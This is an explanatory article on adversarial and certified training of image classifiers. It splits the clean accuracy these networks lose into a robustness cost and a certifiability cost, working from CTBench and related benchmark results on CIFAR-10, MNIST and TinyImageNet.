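# How Much Accuracy Certified Models Lose to Robustness and How Much to Provability

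## What are adversarial training, certified training and a robustness proof?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks. If a network is trained in the ordinary way, someone who knows its weights can usually make it return the wrong label by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Adversarial training alters the training pictures to fool the network while it learns, which makes it far better at resisting known attacks. Certified training produces classifiers for which a separate program, a verifier, can prove for many individual pictures that no change below a set size will alter the label. Both kinds of training usually make the classifier less accurate on unaltered pictures.

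How much accuracy a network loses depends on the kind of training. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained one architecture in all three ways on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The architecture, CNN7, has seven convolutional and linear layers and is the usual testbed for certified training. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures it labels correctly, was 91.3% after standard training, 78.7% after adversarial training and 54.3% after the most accurate form of certified training. The certified network therefore loses 37 points compared with the standard one. Of these, 12.6 are the robustness cost, which is the loss from adversarial training alone and leaves a robust network that nobody can verify. The other 24.4 are the certifiability cost, the extra loss that comes with the proof.

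### The worst case inside a box

Both robust networks in that comparison were trained for a perturbation radius of ε = 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an attacker may move every value independently up or down by at most 8 steps. The permitted pictures form a box around the original, called an ℓ∞ ball because the ℓ∞ distance between two pictures is the largest difference in any single pixel value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values with up to 17 choices for each, so the box contains too many pictures to check one by one.

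An attacker can use the gradient of the network's loss (a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right label) to find which way to change each pixel. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took a standard network that read 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly and changed every pixel once, by the full radius of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raised the loss. Accuracy fell to 6.4%. That radius is large, and a much smaller one is enough to fool a network that classifies photographs.

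The same paper set out the objective that both kinds of robust training pursue. Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(f(x), y) small, where x is a picture, y its correct label and f the network. Robust training replaces the loss at x with the largest loss anywhere in the box B(x, ε):

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(f(x′), y) ]

The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker can cause by changing the picture within the permitted limits, and training adjusts the network to minimize that loss. If the worst-case loss is small for a picture, no permitted change to that picture fools the network. The loss has many separate peaks as a function of the pixels, and finding the highest one exactly takes too much computation to do inside a training loop. Adversarial and certified training both replace the exact maximum with an estimate that is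 faster to compute, which is too low in adversarial training and too high in certified training.

### Adversarial training: a bound from below

Adversarial training runs an attack on a training picture, then updates the network's weights using the loss at whatever point the attack reaches. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the box, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any pixel that has left the box back to the boundary, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255 when training on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255.

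PGD finds a point inside the box, so the loss there can't exceed the maximum loss in the box. The training loss is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and reducing it doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss falls. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) describes a severe failure called "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network trained against a one-step attack keeps resisting that attack while its accuracy under PGD falls to about 0%.

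PGD can miss the true maximum loss, although Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that it comes close. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of PGD missing such a peak. A small network still classifies a handwritten eight correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts, but an exhaustive search of the same box found a version that the network classifies as a two.

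The same doubt hangs over adversarial accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly under attack. A weak attack makes a network look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to make this harder to do by accident. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as lost if any one of them succeeds:

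- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls
- the same method with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong labels
- an attack that looks for the smallest change that produces an error
- a random search that uses only the network's outputs and no gradients

The variety of attacks matters because a single attack can fail for purely numerical reasons. If a network's output scores are very large, the usual loss becomes so flat that its gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to step in. Dividing all the scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any prediction. For one such CIFAR-10 network, the PGD variant with the usual loss left accuracy at 79.67%, while the full ensemble cut it to 40.22%. AutoAttack lowered the reported adversarial accuracy by more than 10 points for 13 of 49 published models. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network lost only three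 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, which is decent evidence that adversarial training gives real resistance. AutoAttack is still a common test, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) relies on it. But because it is a set of attacks, a better attack could always lower the measured accuracy again.

### Certified training: a bound from above

Certified training instead computes limits that the network's outputs cannot leave for any input in the box, and trains the network on the worst outputs within those limits. The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, one layer at a time.

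Mao and colleagues illustrate a robustness proof with a network of one hidden neuron, y = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2), whose inputs both lie between −1 and 1. ReLU, the most common activation function in these networks, returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, so ReLU(x1 + x2) lies between 0 and 2, and so does y. This proves that y ≥ 0 for every permitted input without testing each one. If y were the right label's score minus a rival label's score, the rival could tie (at x1 = x2 = 1) but never score higher.

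Real layers work the same way with more numbers. Each interval can be described by its midpoint μ and half-width r. A layer that multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds b produces intervals with midpoint Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. In the toy network, the inputs have midpoint 0 and half-width 1 and both weights are 1, so the sum has midpoint 0 and half-width 2, as before.

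Gowal and colleagues turn these bounds into a training loss by giving the right label the lowest score the bounds allow and every other label the highest. The loss on these pessimistic scores is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, and is often larger because there may be no single picture in the box that produces all the scores together. If this upper bound is small enough, it proves that no permitted change to the picture can make the network choose a wrong label. With the usual cross-entropy loss, any value below log 2 (about 0.69) is small enough, because the right label then keeps more than half the probability even on the pessimistic scores.

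Training on that loss from the first step tends to fail. Gowal and colleagues start with ordinary training at radius zero, then slowly widen the box and shift weight from the ordinary loss to the pessimistic one. Computing the bounds takes about as much work as two extra passes through the network. On a small digit classifier, a round of IBP training took 3.5 seconds, against 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps and 1.5 for standard training. But IBP training lowers clean accuracy, partly because interval bounds are loose. Newer methods therefore mix the attack loss with the interval loss. One of them, MTL-IBP, produced the 54.3% network above.

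### What a verifier does

After training, a verifier tries to prove, for each test picture, that the right label's lead over every rival stays positive across the whole box. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verifier. A complete verifier finds the smallest lead exactly, so it settles every case given enough time. An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on the lead. A positive bound proves that the picture is safe, but a negative one could mean either that the network has a real weakness there or that the bound is too loose. IBP is the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation.

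The difficulty comes from unstable neurons. A ReLU neuron is unstable for a given picture if its input is positive at some points in the box and negative at others. The neuron in the toy network is unstable, since x1 + x2 ranges from −2 to 2. If both inputs were limited to values between 0.5 and 1, the sum would always be positive and the neuron would output it unchanged. A network without unstable neurons is a linear function on the box, so its minimum is easy to find.

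Counting unstable neurons exactly is hard, so researchers estimate a range. They get a lower bound by counting the neurons that switch across random samples from the box, and an upper bound by using interval bounds to exclude neurons that cannot switch. In their certifiably trained CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255, Mao and colleagues found a lower bound of 1.0% to 1.5% of neurons and an upper bound of 1.3% to 3.4%, depending on the training method.

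*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses a slightly larger example to show how a complete verifier works. The network computes y = −ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2), with both inputs between −2 and 2, and the goal is to prove that y > −5. Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU separately, at 4, so it proves only that y ≥ −8. That bound is too loose because the two neurons receive opposite inputs and can't both be active.

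Branch and bound splits the problem on an unstable neuron. Suppose x1 + x2 is positive or zero. Then the second neuron outputs 0 and y = −(x1 + x2), which is at least −4. Suppose instead that x1 + x2 is negative. Then the first neuron outputs 0, and by symmetry y is again at least −4. The two cases cover everything, so y > −5 holds. (A better incomplete verifier gets there without splitting. It caps each unstable ReLU with a straight line, here (s + 4)/2 for one neuron and (4 − s)/2 for the other, where s = x1 + x2. The caps always add up to 4.)

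On a real network the verifier repeats this many times. It computes a lower bound for each piece of the problem and discards the pieces where the bound already proves robustness. If it finds an input that fools the network, it stops and reports the counterexample. Otherwise it splits a remaining piece on another unstable neuron. Once a piece has no unstable neurons left, the network is linear there and the answer is exact, so the search always ends in a proof or a counterexample.

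It may take a long time, because n unstable neurons can produce 2ⁿ pieces and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Their proof encodes one of those problems, 3-SAT, as a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three true-or-false statements to be true, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment satisfies all the clauses. If true is written as 1 and false as 0, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 when any of the three statements is true and 0 when none is. A network that adds up these expressions for m clauses can output m only if the whole formula has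 a solution, so a fast exact verifier for all ReLU networks could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

That statement applies to the worst possible network, and trained networks are often much easier to verify. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per picture, with a looser method as a fallback, and on small digit classifiers it rarely ran out of time. They counted any unresolved picture as a failure. Most published figures follow this convention, so even a complete verifier may understate a network's robustness when it has a time limit.

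### Two accuracies with the truth in between

True robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly everywhere in the box. Researchers usually can't measure it directly for larger networks, but they can bound it. It is at least the certified accuracy, which is the share of pictures with a proof, and at most the adversarial accuracy, which is the share the network still labels correctly under attack. The pictures in between have neither a proof nor a successful attack against them. This gap can be small. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a certifiably trained digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 93.32%, its adversarial accuracy was 93.96%, a gap of 0.64 percentage points.

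The two robust kinds of network in the comparison differ in the width of this gap. The third kind, the standard network, has high clean accuracy and almost no robustness. On a shrunken version of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, Gowal and colleagues found that PGD at a radius of just 1/255 defeated a standard network on every test picture.

An adversarially trained network is robust but unverifiable. The CNN7 with 78.7% clean accuracy kept about 36% accuracy under AutoAttack, yet its certified accuracy is listed as roughly zero. Mao and colleagues ran their branch-and-bound verifier, MN-BaB, on the first ten test images for up to 1,000 seconds each and obtained no proofs. The network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from near 0% to 36%. "Unverifiable" here means that one verifier found no proofs in a fixed time, which doesn't show that the network is fragile.

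A certifiably trained network is provably robust on the images where the verifier succeeds. For the CNN7 with 54.3% clean accuracy, the true robust accuracy lies between 35.4%, the lower bound from proofs, and 36.0%, the upper bound from attacks.

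## How large is each cost when the radius and the network are the same?

Splitting a certified network's loss of accuracy into two costs takes three networks. Write A_std, A_adv and A_cert for the clean accuracies of a standard, an adversarially trained and a certifiably trained network. Then

total loss = A_std − A_cert = (A_std − A_adv) + (A_adv − A_cert)

The first bracket is the robustness cost and the second is the certifiability cost. A_adv cancels out when they are added, so the total depends only on the standard and certified networks. The choice of adversarially trained network affects only how the total is split. For example, using one with 3 points lower clean accuracy moves 3 points from the certifiability cost to the robustness cost.

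### What the three networks must share

The two differences in accuracy measure the effect of the training method only if all three networks have the same architecture, training data and training schedule, and were tuned with equal effort. The two robust networks must also have the same perturbation radius. Accuracies collected from different papers rarely meet these conditions, and the resulting errors can be as large as the differences themselves.

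A mismatch in radius is the easiest kind to spot and distorts comparisons the most. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, a CNN7 trained against PGD at 2/255 has a clean accuracy of 88.67%, and a certified CNN7 trained for the same radius has 78.82%, almost 10 points lower. A CNN7 trained against PGD at 8/255 has 78.71%, so comparing it with the certified network at 2/255 would wrongly suggest that provability doesn't reduce accuracy.

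Architecture matters nearly as much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with standard classifiers. The 98 models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 trail the best standard classifier on record by an average of 12.01 points, but they trail a standard network of the same or a closely related architecture by only 7.59. So more than a third of the accuracy apparently lost to robustness came from comparing different networks. On ImageNet at 4/255, the average gap falls from 17.88 points to 8.52. Bunzel often had to use a related architecture, but the gap is similar, at 7.92 points, for the 41 exact matches on CIFAR-10. Even these pairs don't match fully, because the standard accuracies come from other people's papers and code, with their own training schedules.

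The effects of schedule and tuning are harder to judge from published results. De Palma and colleagues also trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but for 160 epochs (passes through the training pictures) where Mao and colleagues used 240. The PGD network reached 77.07% in the De Palma experiment and 78.71% in the Mao experiment, while the IBP network reached 39.37% and 48.51%. The certifiability cost of IBP is therefore 37.7 points in the first experiment and 30.2 in the second, with the same architecture, radius and pair of methods. The experiments differ in more than training length, so it isn't clear which choice matters most, but certified training seems much more sensitive to such choices than adversarial training. De Palma and colleagues criticise a 2023 comparison by De Bartolomeis and colleagues for using different schedules and optimizers for different methods, and a weak adversarial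 baseline.

Using the same architecture for every method isn't neutral either, because researchers settled on CNN7 for how well certified training works on it. De Palma and colleagues computed the interval loss of untrained networks at radius 24/255 and got about 870,000 for CNN7 and about 2 × 10¹⁶ for PreActResNet18, a deeper network common in work on adversarial training. They could not apply pure IBP training to PreActResNet18 in that network's usual training setup. A comparison on CNN7 therefore leaves out any accuracy that adversarial training could gain from an architecture that doesn't work with interval bounds.

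### The gap inside one network is a different quantity

The certifiability cost is the difference in clean accuracy between two networks. It is easy to confuse with the gap between adversarial and certified accuracy in a single network.

A network's certifiability cost can differ widely from the gap between its accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues trained one network with MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 and ran three verifiers on it. Interval arithmetic proved 0.62% of the test pictures robust. CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter linear bounds for the final output, proved 23.31%, and the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB proved 64.41%. Under attack, the network still classified 67.69% of the pictures correctly, so the gap is 67, 44 or 3 points depending on the verifier. Its clean accuracy is 78.82% and its certifiability cost is 9.85 points whichever verifier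 is used.

Attacks on the PGD network for the same radius leave 72.41% of pictures correct, but MN-BaB proved none of those it tried, so the gap is about 72 points. This gap is the reason to give up accuracy for certifiability. A verifier that closed it would let people keep the PGD network and its higher clean accuracy.

### How CTBench matches the networks

Researchers working on certified training tended to copy their rivals' published numbers, which were obtained with different verifiers and time limits, and to tune their own methods too little. Mao and colleagues therefore built CTBench, a single code library, and used it to train CNN7 with two adversarial and six certified methods in five settings: MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits) at radii 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet (64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes) at 1/255.

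Within each setting, the robust methods used the same number of epochs, optimizer, learning rate, random seed and length of the phase in which the radius grows. Mao and colleagues then tuned hyperparameters such as the strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights) for each method. They aimed for the highest certified accuracy and treated any gain in clean accuracy as a bonus.

They also fixed a fault in some earlier implementations, which updated the batch normalization statistics in CNN7 more than once per training step. Batch normalization layers rescale values using the mean and spread of the current batch of pictures. Computing these statistics once per step made it possible to mix the robust loss with the ordinary loss on unaltered pictures, and at small radii this mixture greatly improved both clean and certified accuracy.

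Together, the corrections and tuning reduced the best newer method's lead over IBP on MNIST at 0.3 from 0.52 points of certified accuracy in the literature to 0.15 in CTBench. Later work has built on the library, including *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which uses a teacher network to help train a certified network.

The table gives results for standard training, PGD and two of the six certified methods. IBP is the oldest and simplest of these six, and MTL-IBP has or ties for the highest clean accuracy in every setting. Each cell for a robust network lists clean, adversarial and certified accuracy, in percent. Mao and colleagues give only clean accuracy for standard training, with one figure per dataset.

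| Setting | Standard | PGD | IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.47 / 98.97 / ≈0 | 98.87 / 98.27 / 98.26 | 99.18 / 98.44 / 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.43 / 93.83 / ≈0 | 98.54 / 94.30 / 93.80 | 98.74 / 94.55 / 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 / 72.41 / ≈0 | 67.49 / 56.10 / 55.99 | 78.82 / 67.69 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.71 / 35.93 / ≈0 | 48.51 / 35.48 / 35.28 | 54.28 / 36.02 / 35.41 |
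| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 / 33.16 / ≈0 | 26.77 / 19.84 / 19.82 | 35.97 / 28.49 / 27.73 |

The adversarial accuracies of the PGD networks were measured with AutoAttack, and those of the certified networks with a PGD attack plus MN-BaB's search for counterexamples. Mao and colleagues judge the two tests about equally strong, with the second slightly stronger on certified networks.

The PGD and MTL-IBP networks are well matched but not identically trained, and the remaining differences shift the comparison in both directions. The PGD networks trained only on attacked images, while MTL-IBP gave unaltered images 10% of its loss on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 30% on TinyImageNet and on MNIST at 0.1. Including unaltered images probably raises MTL-IBP's clean accuracy and makes the accuracy lost to provability look smaller than it would if PGD had used the same mixture. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255,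 MTL-IBP also ran its training attack over twice the radius, which probably lowers its clean accuracy. For MNIST at 0.1, every method trained at 0.2.

PGD training used a one-step attack with three random starts on TinyImageNet, compared with eight or ten steps on CIFAR-10. Weaker attacks tend to leave clean accuracy higher. In De Palma and colleagues' experiment at 8/255, clean accuracy was 79.81% with five steps and 77.07% with ten. The robustness cost on TinyImageNet may therefore be a little too low. At 8/255, PGD training took about 18 hours on one graphics card and MTL-IBP about 6, so the certified network had no advantage in computing time.

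### The subtraction

Mao and colleagues don't report the two costs, but anyone can calculate them from their published accuracies. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with MTL-IBP:

robustness cost = 91.27 − 88.67 = 2.60

certifiability cost = 88.67 − 78.82 = 9.85

The total loss is 12.45 points, of which the certifiability cost is 9.85 points, or 79%. The table below shows the same calculation for every setting, in percentage points of clean accuracy. The share is the certifiability cost of MTL-IBP divided by the total loss.

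| Setting | Robustness cost | Certifiability cost, MTL-IBP | Share | Certifiability cost, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 91% | 0.60 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 91% | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2.60 | 9.85 | 79% | 21.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.56 | 24.43 | 66% | 30.20 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1.18 | 10.81 | 90% | 20.01 |

On CNN7, provability lowers accuracy more than robustness does in all five settings. On photographs, provability accounts for between two thirds and nine tenths of the accuracy loss, even with the certified method that keeps the most clean accuracy. With plain IBP, its share is higher, from 71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to 94% on TinyImageNet.

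Both costs grow with the radius on CIFAR-10. Between 2/255 and 8/255, the robustness cost rises almost fivefold and the certifiability cost about 2.5-fold, so certifiability's share of the total falls from 79% to 66%. The certifiability cost still rises by more percentage points (14.6 against 10.0).

Part of the reason is that MTL-IBP relies more on interval bounds at the larger radius. In the best settings that Mao and colleagues found, the interval loss has a weight of only 0.01 at 2/255, with the other 0.99 on the attack loss, and a weight of 0.5 at 8/255. The certified network for the small radius is therefore trained almost like an adversarial one, though it still loses nearly 10 points of accuracy. IBP trains on the interval loss alone at both radii, and its certifiability cost is already 21 points at 2/255 and rises only to 30 at 8/255.

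De Palma and colleagues found the same trend at larger radii, using ten-step PGD and plain IBP on CNN7. The last column is again calculated by subtraction.

| Radius, CIFAR-10 | PGD, clean accuracy | IBP, clean accuracy | Certifiability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 77.07 | 39.37 | 37.70 |
| 16/255 | 58.44 | 31.65 | 26.79 |
| 24/255 | 39.99 | 23.51 | 16.48 |

Here the certifiability cost shrinks as the radius grows. A standard network's accuracy doesn't depend on the radius, so the robustness cost rises by as much as the PGD column falls, which is 37 points between 8/255 and 24/255. If the standard network scores the 91.27% that Mao and colleagues measured, the certifiability share drops from 73% to 45% and then to 24%.

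The certifiability cost can shrink at large radii simply because adversarial training lowers accuracy nearly as much as certified training does, so a smaller cost doesn't mean that proofs become easy. A program that gives every CIFAR-10 picture the same label scores 10%, and the IBP network at 24/255 is only 13.5 points above that. It has little accuracy left to lose, and the PGD network's accuracy is also falling towards 10%.

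The floor also complicates comparisons between datasets. Certifiability reduces accuracy by similar amounts on TinyImageNet at 1/255 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 10.81 and 9.85 points. But the PGD network on TinyImageNet has an accuracy of only 46.78%, so the loss there equals 23% of that network's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the relative loss is 11% at 2/255 and 31% at 8/255. The relative loss on TinyImageNet is therefore more than twice that on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, even though 1/255 is half that radius and the smallest in the benchmark.

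On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the PGD and MTL-IBP networks resist attack equally well, although MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is 24 points lower. The certified network gives up clean accuracy for provability, but its measured robustness is no lower than the PGD network's (though another adversarial method in the benchmark reaches 42.48% adversarial accuracy). At the two smaller radii, MTL-IBP has both lower clean accuracy and lower adversarial accuracy than PGD. The adversarial gap is 4.7 points on both CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet. The certifiability cost understates the loss in these two cases because its formula counts only clean accuracy.

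### Which differences exceed the noise

All MNIST costs are below one point, but the certifiability costs, 0.29 points at radius 0.1 and 0.69 points at radius 0.3, are probably not accidents of a single training run. When Mao and colleagues repeated the certified runs with three random seeds, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy averaged 99.16% at radius 0.1 and 98.75% at radius 0.3. The standard deviations were 0.03 and 0.02 points, many times smaller than the costs.

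The robustness costs on MNIST, 0.03 and 0.07 points, are indistinguishable from zero. They amount to three and seven pictures in a test set of 10,000. The standard deviations for clean accuracy on MNIST range from 0.01 to 0.08 points across the six certified methods, and Mao and colleagues give no repeated runs for PGD or standard training. EDAC, the benchmark's second adversarial method, scored slightly above the standard network at both radii (99.58% and 99.51% against 99.50%). The 91% shares therefore mean little more than that nearly all of a very small loss goes to provability.

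The noise matters less on photographs. The standard deviation of MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is 0.16 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.17 on TinyImageNet, and 0.49 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In that last setting, the run in the main results reached 54.28%, above the three-seed average of 53.72%. Using the average raises the certifiability cost from 24.43 to 24.99 points and its share from 66% to 67%.

The robustness cost of 1.18 points on TinyImageNet is the least certain of the photograph results, since it comes from one standard run and one PGD run. De Palma and colleagues trained their ten-step PGD network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 five times and found a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.31 points around the mean. If runs on TinyImageNet vary about as much, the cost is more than noise, but its size could easily be off by half a point.

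### What the split leaves open

The formula measures the accuracy gaps between three networks but doesn't explain them. No one could trace 12.56 points of the certified network's errors at 8/255 to robustness. MTL-IBP trains from scratch on a different loss, rather than starting from the finished PGD network and giving up another 24 points, and each network may misclassify pictures that the other gets right. Better adversarial training could remove the whole 12.56-point robustness cost without raising the certified network's accuracy. The total would stay at 37 points, and the formula would assign all of them to certifiability.

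Each cost also depends on settings that the researcher chooses. Lowering the weight on MTL-IBP's interval loss to zero turns it into adversarial training, which removes both the certifiability cost and the proofs. Shifting all the weight in adversarial training from attacked to unaltered pictures gives the standard network, with no robustness cost and no robustness. Intermediate settings produce a range of networks, and Mao and colleagues traced part of this range for three certified methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. As they relaxed the interval loss, clean and certified accuracy at first rose together. Past a certain point, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell steeply. A certifiability cost is therefore meaningful only when reported with the certified accuracy achieved.

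CTBench picks the point on each curve with the highest certified accuracy, but a network at a nearby point can lose much less accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) searched for the whole curve on the same CNN7 architecture. It tuned several methods, including SABR, which applies interval bounds only to a small box around an adversarial example. For each setting, the table compares one of the paper's SABR networks with CTBench's MTL-IBP network and subtracts the accuracy of each from CTBench's PGD accuracy.

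| Setting | MTL-IBP in CTBench, clean / certified | Retuned SABR, clean / certified | Certifiability cost, CTBench | Certifiability cost, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 9.85 | 6.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 24.43 | 22.65 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 42.10 / 27.42 | 10.81 | 4.68 |

On TinyImageNet, giving up 0.31 points of certified accuracy cuts the certifiability cost by more than half. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, giving up 1.15 points cuts it by less than a tenth. The certifiability cost still exceeds the robustness cost in all three settings, making up 72%, 64% and 80% of the two combined.

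These lower figures don't meet one of the matching conditions, because Kaulen and colleagues gave each certified method 300 trials per setting and nobody gave the PGD network a comparable search. A retuned PGD network might also gain clean accuracy, which would raise the certifiability cost again. Kaulen and colleagues also followed the field's practice, which they call "clearly problematic", of choosing settings by their results on the test pictures, as Mao and colleagues had done. When they instead chose settings for CIFAR-10 on pictures set aside from the training data, the networks were worse at 2/255 in every case and at 8/255 in almost every case. The published accuracies of certified networks are therefore somewhat too high. Certified methods have more settings to adjust than PGD does, so they probably benefit more from this practice, which would make the true certifiability costs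 slightly larger than the subtraction gives.

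## Does the answer depend on which robust model is used for comparison?

The choice of adversarially trained network changes how the accuracy loss is split between robustness and certifiability, but it doesn't change the total. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the standard and MTL-IBP networks differ by 36.99 points in clean accuracy. Published clean accuracies for adversarially trained CNN7 networks at that radius range from 73.55% to 79.81%, so the loss attributed to certifiability is between 19 and 26 points, depending on which network is the baseline.

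### Six baselines on one architecture

The table compares six of these networks. The 240-epoch networks come from Mao and colleagues, the 160-epoch ones from De Palma and colleagues (averages of five runs) and the 30-epoch ones from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. EDAC is a variant of adversarial training that takes an extra gradient step so that robustness learned on the training images carries over better to new ones. It took about 36 hours to train in CTBench, twice as long as PGD. The last three columns all use the same standard and MTL-IBP networks. The share is certifiability's part of the total.

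| Method | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack | Robustness cost | Certifiability cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 240 | 78.71 | 35.93 | 12.56 | 24.43 | 66% |
| EDAC | 240 | 78.95 | 42.48 | 12.32 | 24.67 | 67% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 160 | 77.07 | 40.14 | 14.20 | 22.79 | 62% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 160 | 79.81 | 37.32 | 11.46 | 25.53 | 69% |
| PGD | 30 | 76.14 | 42.55 | 15.13 | 21.86 | 59% |
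| EDAC | 30 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 17.72 | 19.27 | 52% |

The accuracy lost to provability is about equal to the accuracy lost to robustness when the last network is the baseline, and more than twice as large when the five-step PGD network is the baseline.

Some of the six networks are better baselines than others. The 240-epoch EDAC network beats the 30-epoch one on both clean and adversarial accuracy, so robustness doesn't require the weaker network's low clean accuracy. Using the weaker network as the baseline shifts more than 5 points of the accuracy loss from certifiability to robustness without good reason. The 240-epoch EDAC network also beats two of the PGD networks on both measures. It fails to beat the 30-epoch PGD network on both only because that network resists attack on seven more pictures in 10,000, though its clean accuracy is 2.8 points lower. The best baselines are therefore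 240-epoch EDAC and five-step PGD, and with either one, certifiability accounts for slightly more than two thirds of the loss. CTBench's PGD network gives nearly the same result, despite having the worst adversarial accuracy of the six, because its clean accuracy happens to be close to that of the 240-epoch EDAC network.

The 30-epoch EDAC network is the teacher in the distillation paper, which trains a certified "student" network partly to imitate an adversarially trained one. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that the student's clean accuracy is 19.86 points lower than this teacher's. The same student is 25.26 points below the 240-epoch EDAC network. The choice of teacher hardly affects the students' clean accuracy, which ranges from 53.17% to 53.90% across four different teachers.

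The choice of baseline matters less at smaller radii. On TinyImageNet, PGD and EDAC differ by 0.01 points of clean accuracy and have the same adversarial accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, EDAC has 89.18% clean accuracy, and using it as the baseline raises certifiability's share of the lost accuracy from 79% to 83%. An adversarially trained network that also copied its teacher's internal features reached 89.52% clean and 73.55% adversarial accuracy at that radius, both higher than PGD's. With that network as the baseline, robustness accounts for 1.75 points of the lost accuracy and certifiability for 10.70, or 86% of the total.

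A good baseline must be robust as well as accurate on clean images. One CNN7 in the distillation experiments was trained to match a robust teacher's outputs on clean images only. At 8/255, its clean accuracy was 81.32%, higher than that of any network in the table, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.52%.

### Why the baselines differ

With PGD training (ten-step in the two longer runs), adversarial accuracy falls as training gets longer, from 42.55% after 30 epochs to 40.14% after 160 and 35.93% after 240. This looks like robust overfitting, in which a network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting attacks on new ones.

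These runs differ in optimizer as well as training length. The 30-epoch network used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate that rose to 0.2 and fell back to zero, while the longer runs used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Comparing 30 epochs with 240 therefore can't separate the effect of the schedule from that of the optimizer.

The 160- and 240-epoch runs are more alike. Both used Adam with the same starting learning rate and the same limit on gradient size, so the optimizer can't explain the 4.2-point gap between them. They differed in their initial weights and in how they discouraged large weights. De Palma and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks each weight in proportion to its size and is a common remedy for robust overfitting. Mao and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights, and at 8/255 they set it to a twentieth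 of the strength they used for PGD at 2/255. De Palma and colleagues suspect that this choice weakened CTBench's baseline, but they didn't compare the two penalties directly.

Cutting EDAC's training from 240 to 30 epochs and changing the optimizer lowers its clean accuracy by 5.4 points and barely changes its adversarial accuracy. The same changes lower PGD's clean accuracy by 2.6 points but raise its adversarial accuracy by 6.6. If robust overfitting explains the lower adversarial accuracy of the long PGD run, EDAC seems to avoid most of it.

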